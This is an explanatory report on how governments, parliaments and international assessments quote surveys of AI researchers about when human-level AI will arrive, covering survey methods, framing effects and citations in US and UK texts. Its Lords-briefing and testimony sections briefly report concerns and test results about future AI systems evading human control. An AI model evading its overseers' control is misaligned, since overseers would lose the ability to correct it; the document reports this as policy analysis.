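# How Governments, Legislatures and International Assessments Use Surveys of AI Researchers on When Human-Level AI Will Arrive

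## The surveys and the figures officials can quote

Since the 2010s, several groups of researchers have asked people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) when machines will match or outperform humans at every task. These timeline surveys ask when AI will reach a stated milestone, or how likely it is to do so by a given year. Governments, parliamentary committees and international scientific panels quote the results in strategies, hearings, bills and assessments, sometimes giving only a year, such as 2047 or 2061.

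A year quoted on its own leaves out who was surveyed, how the question described an event nobody has seen, and how thousands of conflicting answers were combined into one number. In the best-known survey, two descriptions of what sounds like the same event give dates 69 years apart.

### The surveys in circulation

The main series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, who leads the group, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. In late October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". In April 2026, a review from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still gave the 2023 median. Anyone who quotes the series in 2026 is therefore probably quoting answers from 2023.

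For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the past year at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full account. It came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, so an official who cites a "2024" or "2025" survey of AI authors may well be citing opinions from autumn 2023.

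The 2022 round was smaller. AI Impacts invited authors from only two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered between June and August, a response rate of 17%. The 2016 round drew on the same two conferences and had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round. The 2023 round drew on six venues, so a change in the answers since 2022 could reflect a change in who answered. Grace and colleagues checked this and found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

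AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26% but suggests a rate nearer 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A bigger concern is that people who already think human-level AI is near may be keener to answer. Against this, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. AI Impacts did find that people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate. They expect human-level AI sooner than everyone else, so a balanced sample would probably give slightly earlier dates. AI Impacts is judging its own work here, but it looked up the backgrounds of people who never replied, so it could compare them with those who did.

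Two other surveys give dates. Although Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* is cited here as 2025, they ran the survey in 2012 and 2013, published it in 2016, and posted it again as a preprint in August 2025. Their respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts later used the same term but defined it differently, so two official texts that use the term may be referring to different events.

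Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the other in 2019. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 answered, about 20%. The median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, close to the 2061 and 2060 from the AI Impacts surveys before and after it, but the match is weaker than it appears. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, including the definition of the milestone, and that much of their data does not allow a direct comparison.

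Official texts sometimes cite a survey's size, but those that call AI Impacts' 2023 survey the largest ever of AI researchers are now out of date. The description was fair when the survey came out, but *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a survey of more than 4,000. That survey was designed to capture attitudes to a range of issues, and by AI Impacts' account only 4% of the people contacted responded, so the larger sample is not obviously better. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. "A survey of AI researchers" in a policy document can therefore mean a survey about fears or preferences as easily as one about dates.

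### Two descriptions of human-level AI

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached once unaided machines can do every task better and at lower cost than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached once machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The dates are therefore forecasts of when such machines could be built, not of when employers will have replaced their staff. An official who uses them to predict unemployment is adding an assumption about adoption that the respondents did not make.

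In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every occupation (FAOL) was more than sixty years later than the median for when they could do every task (HLMI). One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. And before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about surgeons, or whichever job seems hardest to automate, may make full automation seem further off. In the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors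 on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may read "occupation" as including physical work in a way that "task" does not, or may consider adoption despite the instruction not to.

If the two questions describe one event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in the answers caused only by how the question is asked. In that case the respondents as a group have no firm date in mind, and both medians deserve less weight than the printed year suggests. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that people have reported the HLMI figure far more widely than the FAOL figure, although the two have equal prominence in the survey paper. He argues that publishing two headline results without a combined one left room for selective reading.

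### How three answers become one date

The 2023 survey's figure of 2047 is the result of a simple calculation, not a date that any respondent gave as the view of the field.

AI Impacts split the respondents at random into two groups and collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each person. The fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years group estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

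The phrasing of the question already affects the answers at this stage. In the raw data that Adamczewski sets out, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were 5, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-years group, they were a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The median answer for a 50% chance was therefore 20 years in the first group and 40 in the second, although respondents were assigned to the groups at random. Every AI Impacts round has shown the same pattern, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which phrasing is more accurate.

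The next step turns each person's three points into a smooth curve. Call it F_i(t): the probability that person *i* would give to HLMI having arrived by year *t*. It starts at zero and climbs towards one. Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable settings, and choose the settings that minimise the squared misses at the three points:

(p₁ − F_i(t₁))² + (p₂ − F_i(t₂))² + (p₃ − F_i(t₃))²

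Here each *p* is a probability and each *t* is the matching year. A curve with two settings can match two points exactly but usually not three, so it misrepresents some people's answers. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he instead used curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed, so the imperfect fit is not a good reason to dispute the 2047 figure.

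A better place to look is the averaging. For every year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of all the individual probabilities:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

They give the two phrasings equal weight. Averaging the years themselves would not work because a few people give enormous numbers. For the question about a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20 years.

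The survey median is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. For HLMI in the 2023 survey that is 2047.

The survey median of 2047 is the year by which the average probability researchers gave for human-level AI reaches 50%, so "half of AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" misstates the result. If only two people had responded, one giving a probability of 95% for 2047 and the other 5%, the average would be 50% even though neither thought the odds were close to even. The 10% figure is also an average probability across all respondents, not the share of researchers who named that year.

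Other ways of combining the curves are equally reasonable. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. He is more confident that people shouldn't reduce the survey to the 50% year, and suggests quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 if there is room for only one short phrase.

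### Four dates from one questionnaire

The published 2023 results give a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the corresponding years are 2037 and 2116. All four years appear in the same abstract, so an official can accurately quote any of them, even though the earliest and latest are 89 years apart.

The paper also contains less prominent dates. The median for HLMI is 17 years after the survey, or about 2040, in the fixed-probabilities group alone, and 34 years, or about 2057, in the fixed-years group alone. AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same pace, the typical respondent's area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, around 2042. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the averaged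 FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents lowered the average by giving full automation little chance even centuries from now.

Readers of the averaged curve can easily miss how much the experts disagree, because its slope does not measure this. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, a quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. The survey's own chart shades a narrow band around the average, and the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that the band shows how precisely they have measured the average, which improves with a bigger sample, so a narrower band does not mean that the researchers had come closer to agreeing.

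The medians from the three published rounds show how the figures have moved:

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Some texts give the 2022 survey's figure for HLMI as 2059 rather than 2060. Both are correct citations, because AI Impacts first reported 2059 and small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the result to 2060.

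The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. In the following fourteen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it moved by thirteen years and the FAOL median moved by 48. Statistical tests within the fixed-probabilities group indicate that chance is unlikely to explain either shift. Even respondents given the 2023 phrasing that produced later estimates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

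Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program, and those forecasts moved much less. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that can be compared with 2016, 15 had moved later by 2023. The large jump was in answers to the broad questions, which are the most sensitive to wording and which officials have most reason to quote.

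The surveys still have some value. Published AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and an average of many noisy guesses can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. But Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and they treat the size of the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. Grace considers such forecasts rough estimates that more often justify commissioning closer analysis than acting on the exact number.

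### Dates from other sources

Officials can also get a date from expert panels, forecasting platforms and company insiders. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means AI roughly as capable as a person across most tasks, but LEAP sets a higher bar. Its definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in spring 2026 expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system exists, if that happens this century at all.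 Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect and continually update the probabilities that participants submit, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that those participants seem to be unusually interested in AI. Insider estimates come from the executives and staff of companies that build frontier AI. They have commercial reasons to sound confident, but according to the scoring in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), they have lately been only a little too optimistic.

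### What an official can do with a survey

Officials who want to argue for acting now can cite a survey's estimate of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, or point out that the median forecast moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

An official arguing for waiting, or for putting nearer problems first, can also use the same survey by quoting 2116, or can quote 2061 from the 2016 round. The median of 2047 can support either argument, because it falls within a young civil servant's working life but after the period that almost any budget covers.

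An official can instead cite a survey to show that researchers disagree, and then the spread of answers matters more than any single year. The FAOL answers are best suited to this use. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near one, so the average describes almost none of them.

Officials can also discuss when advanced AI might arrive without citing the surveys. They may instead rely on company forecasts, forecasting platforms or a general remark that experts differ, or give no source at all. Leaving the surveys out is informative only in a text that discusses timing, since a strategy that doesn't cover when human-level AI will arrive has no reason to cite them.

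## National strategies, foresight reports and research briefings

Officials from several departments usually have to agree on the wording of a government strategy or foresight report before publication, so these texts are good evidence of what a government was willing to say publicly about the arrival of human-level AI. They are much weaker evidence that the surveys influenced decisions, because a citation shows only that a drafter knew of a survey, not that a minister read it or that it changed any decision.

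The American and British governments have both published texts that deal with timing, and they have used the surveys in noticeably different ways.

### A 2040 median in Washington

In October 2016 the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science and technology policy across the executive branch. Twenty departments and agencies, from the Department of Defense to the Social Security Administration, had seats on the subcommittee that wrote it. The council's Committee on Technology reviewed the report and agreed with its contents. Officials had held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information.

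In a passage on how to monitor progress in AI, the council wrote that 80% of respondents to a survey of AI researchers believed human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and that half thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. The footnote cites Müller and Bostrom, who collected the answers in 2012 and 2013. The council stated the median carefully but was less careful with the milestone, replacing Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" with "General AI", its own term for a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

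The council described the predictions as highly uncertain and cited two reviews in a footnote. In the first, a large review of 50 years of technology forecasts, those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The second covered 95 predictions of when general AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put it within the next 20 years. A forecast of 2040 made in 2012 or 2013 looks about 27 years ahead, so it deserves little trust on the council's evidence.

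The council still thought such surveys useful, especially if researchers repeat them often enough to measure changes in expert judgment. If the predicted date moves several years closer within a year or two, something has probably happened that officials should look into, even if neither prediction is reliable. For more frequent updates, the council suggested forecasting tournaments such as prediction markets, where participants have a financial reason to be accurate. This incentive works much better for nearer events, because a market on whether general AI will exist by 2040 would not pay out for decades.

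### How the council could cite 2040 and advise little action

The council relied little on the survey for its own view of timing. In the cover letter, John Holdren, who directed the White House science office, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote that it was "very unlikely" that machines would broadly match human intelligence in the next 20 years. In the main text, the Committee on Technology endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, but cited no source for that consensus. In a footnote, it gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries from now and recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, which took 40 years.

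"At least decades" is just about compatible with a median of 2040, which was then 24 years away, but "very unlikely" within 20 years is harder to reconcile with it. A 50% chance of general AI by 2040, spread evenly over the years from 2016, implies about a 42% chance by 2036. For arrival by 2036 to be very unlikely, nearly all of that 50% would have to fall in the last four years. Holdren and Smith evidently did not take their view from Müller and Bostrom's respondents, though they may have had good reasons to be more sceptical.

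The National Science and Technology Council's committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on what the government did at the time, because the best policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not those fears turned out to be right. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already posed, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. These recommendations would have been the same if the council had quoted a forecast of 2030 or 2100 instead of 2040.

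The argument is reasonable about which policies to adopt, but it leaves open how much to spend on them. It is not obvious what a government in 2016 would have done about human-level AI that it wouldn't also have done about ordinary AI, and work on making present systems safe plausibly helps with later ones. But a government that expects general AI in 24 years has reason to spend more on long-term research, and to spend it sooner, than one that expects it in a century.

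The council recommended giving priority to basic and long-term AI research because private firms underinvest in basic research, which rarely earns them a return in a reasonable time. It estimated federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and did not base the right amount of spending on any arrival date. This is the clearest sign that the policy argument did not depend on the 2040 figure, since a date would have mattered most to the research budget.

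### Milestones in place of medians

The council spoke well of repeated surveys and forecasting tournaments but formally recommended neither. It asked its AI subcommittee to monitor developments, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and update the list of milestones as expert consensus changed. It also wanted the government to watch for milestones in other countries. It asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress, including how likely they were to reach milestones soon.

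At the workshops, officials asked researchers how a government would recognise that general AI was approaching. Some researchers would look for a single system that can handle broader and less structured tasks. The council's example was a robot that does the full range of housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for one method that does work which used to require several. The rest named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might use that knowledge to write poetry in Russian.

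Officials can check whether milestones like these have been reached, which is a practical advantage over a survey median. They can't check a median of 2040 before that year, and even then the outcome wouldn't strictly show whether it was right, because a median gives the event only a 50% chance of happening by then. Experts may disagree, however, about what reaching a milestone implies for general AI. The council also worried that competition might make commercial labs more secretive, which would make any monitoring harder.

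The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, noticed the survey passage. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published the same month, quoted the passage and the sentence saying that fears of superintelligence should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI". MIRI was already concerned about the subject, and its interest doesn't show whether any agency used the figure.

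### A British strategy without a date

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan published in September 2021, discusses timing under the heading "The longer term" without naming a survey or giving a year. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the strategy, observed that promised breakthroughs have stayed about 20 years away since the 1950s, through repeated rounds of hype and disappointment. The same pattern appears in the 95 old predictions described in the American footnote.

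British officials drew a different lesson from the poor record of prediction. Like the Americans, they put the economic and social effects of existing systems first, but they also took what they called a "firm stance" that the government must watch how the technology evolves, take the possibility of AGI seriously and actively steer AI in a peaceful direction. If forecasts of early arrival have always been wrong, officials may feel safe ignoring the next one, but they also have a reason to keep watch, because nobody can reliably predict a late arrival either.

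Later in the strategy, the government turned this into tasks, none of which required a date for AGI's arrival. It said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose behaviour conflicts with human aims. The Office for AI was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks, and the government promised to monitor progress more precisely and in a more timely way.

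In a joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge who study extreme risks, praised the commitments to monitoring and horizon scanning and asked the government to fund them in its next spending review. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote, with two others, the review of 95 failed or untested predictions that the Americans had cited, but distrusting forecasts is compatible with wanting more monitoring.

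The UK government's strategy cited no survey on when human-level AI will arrive, though it did cite one on recruitment. In that survey, by the Alan Turing Institute and the government's advisory committee, the AI Council, 81% of respondents agreed that there were significant barriers to hiring and keeping top AI talent. Officials did not explain their choice, but they may have found hiring figures easier to use because employers who answer a question about hiring are reporting on something they have experienced.

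The page on the longer term does link to a dispute about timeline surveys. In the linked article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell reply to another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had complained that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of AI researchers for its main data on when human-level intelligence would arrive. He had then run his own survey and argued that the results refuted Bostrom.

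AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of respondents asked when superintelligence would arrive, 7.5% chose the next 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. None chose the next ten years. Etzioni treated the late dates as a sign that experts saw no threat. But Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, was worried all the same. An official who concludes from a distant median that preparation can wait is making the same inference as Etzioni.

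### Two papers for Bletchley, two different dates

In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published several papers on the most advanced AI systems. The main one, *Frontier AI*, came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials described it as a discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk in their announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. An outside panel reviewed the paper and included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who disagree a good deal about AI risk.

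The department wrote that in some surveys of published machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2035. It did not quote a median arrival year. It added that these surveys had been criticized. In an unusually thorough footnote, it named the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, gave the number of respondents and response rate for each, and warned of possible bias from unmeasured characteristics.

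Choosing the 10% point is defensible in a paper about risk. People insure against much less likely events, and a one-in-ten chance within twelve years may call for more preparation than an even chance within forty. But the choice makes the same survey results look considerably more urgent, and the department didn't tell readers that the medians were decades later.

The department's paper presented other evidence alongside the surveys. It noted that several leading companies believed they might succeed this decade in building autonomous AI agents that outperform human experts at most economically valuable tasks. Some forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research effort also gave human-level machine intelligence more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. But the department wrote that many, "if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance generally within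 twenty years. It cited a survey of researchers in natural language processing and an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

The two statements are compatible. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the 2022 AI Impacts survey was 2060, so respondents as a group gave a modest chance of early arrival and also thought arrival within twenty years less likely than not. The word "other" could lead a reader to mistake one group's spread-out forecast for a disagreement between sceptics and optimists who expect human-level AI by 2035.

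The department drew the mild conclusion that more research into AI risk was necessary, which would follow from the uncertainty alone, whatever arrival date anyone forecast. The paper gives figures in its section on future capabilities but not in its discussion of loss of control, the most serious danger. A passage from that discussion, reproduced in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*, contrasts some experts, who believe highly capable agents might come soon, with others who doubt they will ever be possible.

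The companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, came from the Government Office for Science, which consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It reports that the median dates for a 50% likelihood of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068 in surveys from 2011 to 2022, and that responses varied widely. A delegate preparing for the summit could therefore have read 2035 in one British paper and 2040 to 2068 in the other. Both papers are accurate, and both cite the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022.

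The 28-year range is a better summary than a single median, but it is still too narrow. It excludes the AI Impacts answers on full automation of labour, which would have moved the end of the range almost a century later. The officials may have decided that high-level machine intelligence was closer to what they meant by human-level AI, but their paragraph doesn't mention the other answers. A range across survey medians also leaves out most of the disagreement within each survey, though the officials did mention that individuals differed.

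They wrote that surveys of this kind, which go back to the early 1970s, are hard to compare because they use different questions and definitions. Some have small samples or poor designs, and the people who respond may not be typical. They also warned that quantitative forecasts in general rest on assumptions about the future, can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise and often over- or underestimate progress.

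The UK government's science office compared the surveys with other sources. Some polls of the public and prediction platforms gave much earlier dates for AGI. The platform evidence came from one Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which, judging by the question's title, is a lower bar than human-level AI. Estimates from the experts the office consulted ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The office noted that these experts were not a representative sample and that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

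The paper includes the scale that British intelligence analysts use to turn words into probabilities, in which "highly likely" means 80–90% and "almost certain" means 95–100%. The officials wrote that leading models were almost certain to become more capable over the next few years, given enough money, data, computing power and skills, and that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures said. They chose not to use the scale to estimate the probability of AGI arriving by a given year, and wrote only that AGI was "not inevitable" and highly uncertain. This suggests that they didn't regard the survey figures as a sound basis for a judgment of their own.

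### Planning for 2030 without a forecast

The science office also questioned whether AGI was a useful idea for policy. The officials argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, and that a system could be dangerous while still lagging behind humans at many tasks. They also returned to the American committee's reasoning from seven years earlier. They wrote that investing in protection against today's risks was likely to be good preparation for some future ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. The British claim is more cautious because it covers only some future risks, whereas the Americans had claimed that the right policies were almost exactly the same.

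The office wrote five scenarios for 2030 instead of a forecast. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how countries cooperate. In one scenario, open-source developers in the late 2020s combine AI systems into agents that carry out complex plans with little supervision, and the speed of the change surprises many people. In another, narrower systems replace workers in some sectors and provoke a public backlash. The office wanted policymakers to test their proposals against all five scenarios.

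This approach avoids the difficulty with the survey dates. A department can ask whether its plans would still work if autonomous agents arrived in 2028 without knowing whether human-level AI will arrive in 2040 or 2068. Every scenario is set at least ten years before the earliest median in the paper, so officials who used them were preparing for disruptive AI to arrive well before the survey dates. However, because the scenarios have no probabilities, officials can't use them to decide how much to spend on each.

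Between 2016 and 2023, the field made great progress on transfer learning, the milestone that the American council had singled out and the technical problem that researchers had most often named in 2016. By 2023, the office described developers routinely building products by adapting large pre-trained models to new tasks. AI Impacts' median for high-level machine intelligence, however, had hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. An official who followed the council's advice to watch milestones would probably have noticed the progress earlier than one who followed its advice to repeat surveys.

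The science office labelled its October paper as not a statement of government policy, and the UK government said the same of the department's October paper on its publication page. The British texts with the most survey evidence therefore have the least official weight. The 2021 strategy did set policy, but its passages on long-term risk cite no survey figure.

### Briefings for the House of Lords

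Parliamentary research services write short, neutral briefings to help members prepare for debates. Ahead of a debate on AI in July 2023, the House of Lords Library (2023) explained what AGI is and listed it among the existential risks, as a source of long-term danger to humanity, without saying when it might arrive. It did give a timetable for the effect on jobs, taken from a report the government commissioned from the consultancy PwC in 2021. PwC estimated that about 7% of existing UK jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years, 18% within ten and just under 30% within twenty.

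PwC's figures have some of the same weaknesses as the timeline surveys, since they rely partly on an expert workshop's views on what machines will be able to do. But they concern existing jobs and start only five years ahead, so a parliamentarian can use them in a speech about retraining or benefits. A median date for human-level AI is much harder to connect to a decision Parliament is about to take.

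The most recent briefing deals directly with timing but cites no timeline survey. The House of Lords Library prepared it for a short debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. The occasion was a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about future AI systems that might evade human control. McCallum did not say when such systems might arrive. He said that he was not forecasting film plots, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

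The briefing states that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control, but disagree about "when, if ever" losing control of an AI system that works against its overseers will become a significant risk. A survey about when human-level AI will arrive would have addressed that disagreement only indirectly, because it concerns the timing of a danger. The briefing's evidence comes mostly from tests of what existing systems can do. It quotes the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, which reported in December 2025 that some of the capabilities needed to evade human control were improving.

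Test results are appealing because they describe existing systems, and the institute can repeat the tests with each new model, much as the American council had hoped researchers would repeat their surveys. But they do not show how long Parliament has to legislate, and according to the briefing, high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of such incidents makes it difficult for policymakers to reduce the risk. The government had by then promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not published a bill, and campaigners were asking for a ban on superintelligent AI.

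The briefing cites the science office's October 2023 paper for the statement that nobody knows how quickly these capabilities may advance. That paper was more than two years old by the time of the debate. A member of the Lords who wanted a date could follow the footnote and find, on an earlier page of the paper, a range of 2040 to 2068 taken from surveys run no later than 2022.

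## Testimony, committee reports and bills

Witnesses at a legislative hearing choose their words to persuade legislators, so their testimony is good evidence of what an informed person expects a senator to find convincing. It is much weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because a committee hears only from the people it invites. It also cannot show what changed a legislator's mind.

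Since 2023, prominent witnesses have told the US Senate that human-level AI may be close, and others have urged senators to be sceptical. Witnesses on both sides argued without citing a timeline survey, even where one would have supported their case.

### Russell's conversations with other researchers

In July 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Russell said in his written testimony that many researchers felt AGI was on the horizon. He used "AGI" to mean machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension.

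Russell's evidence was what other people in the field had said. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would not be surprised to see something like AGI in the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, used to think AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but had cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years. An unnamed leading researcher thought it "possible from now onwards". Russell also said that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than previously estimated.

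Those conversations amount to an informal poll that falls short of survey standards. Russell did not say how many people he had spoken to, and their answer gives a direction but no date. People who discuss AGI with a well-known critic of current AI development also may not be typical.

Even so, Russell seems to have noticed a real change before it appeared in the surveys. The newest AI Impacts results available in July 2023 predated ChatGPT and put the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060, barely changed since 2016, so a senator who checked Russell's claim against them would have found little support. The median jumped to 2047 only in that October's survey, and even that was later than the latest date in Hinton's range. Talking to colleagues can quickly reveal that opinion is shifting, but it doesn't reliably measure how far.

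Russell was more cautious about timing than the people he quoted. He doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach AGI, and thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed. AI systems would need a consistent internal model of the world, a way of accumulating knowledge and discoveries, and the ability to plan over long periods. He wrote that it is very difficult to predict when researchers will make these breakthroughs.

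Russell's case for acting rested on a failed prediction. In September 1933, someone asked the physicist Lord Rutherford whether people might unlock atomic energy within 25 or 30 years, and he dismissed the idea as "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard read about the speech and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is far better to prepare now and find there was plenty of time than to prepare too late.

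One story can't show that experts usually underestimate new technology. The White House's 2016 report mentions Herbert Simon's prediction about chess, which overestimated it. But Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on human-level AI arriving soon. It holds as long as preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. Russell chose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey, and he was worried then too.

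The argument does not settle how much preparation to do, and Russell's proposals vary widely in how much work they would take. Licensing AI companies, or requiring a built-in way to shut a system down, would be useful even with the AI of 2023. Russell also suggested that computer hardware should eventually run only software with a proof of safety, and admitted that this would be a huge task for governments, industry and users. Replacing the world's computers could take decades, so a legislator would need at least a rough idea of when human-level AI might arrive to decide whether to start.

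### Two statements to the AI Insight Forum

Later in 2023, a group of senators held a series of AI Insight Forums, for which invited experts submitted written statements. One forum, on 29 November, covered risk, alignment (making AI systems' goals match people's) and "doomsday scenarios".

In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, argued that developers would probably soon be able to build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. He conceded that forecasting technical progress is notoriously difficult, but wrote that a growing number of AI researchers, in universities and at the leading companies, thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade and potentially within a few years. He gave no source for this claim and cited no surveys of AI researchers, though he very likely knew of some, because MIRI had quoted the White House's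 survey passage seven years earlier.

"A growing number" is vague, since it would be true even if the share of researchers who thought so had risen only from 2% to 4%. AI Impacts had finished collecting answers for its 2023 survey five weeks before the forum but had not yet published them. With those results, Bourgon could have cited firmer figures, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than before. He would also have had to explain why he wrote "soon" when the median was that far away.

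Bourgon's argument depends less on the word "soon" than it appears to. MIRI believes that nobody is close to solving alignment, that a solution could plausibly take several generations of research, and that human extinction is the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI without one. If the research takes fifty years, AI that arrives in 2060 is still too early. Bourgon could therefore have accepted the latest HLMI median available at the time and still concluded that time was short. A sceptical senator would have to dispute the difficulty of alignment and the likelihood of disaster.

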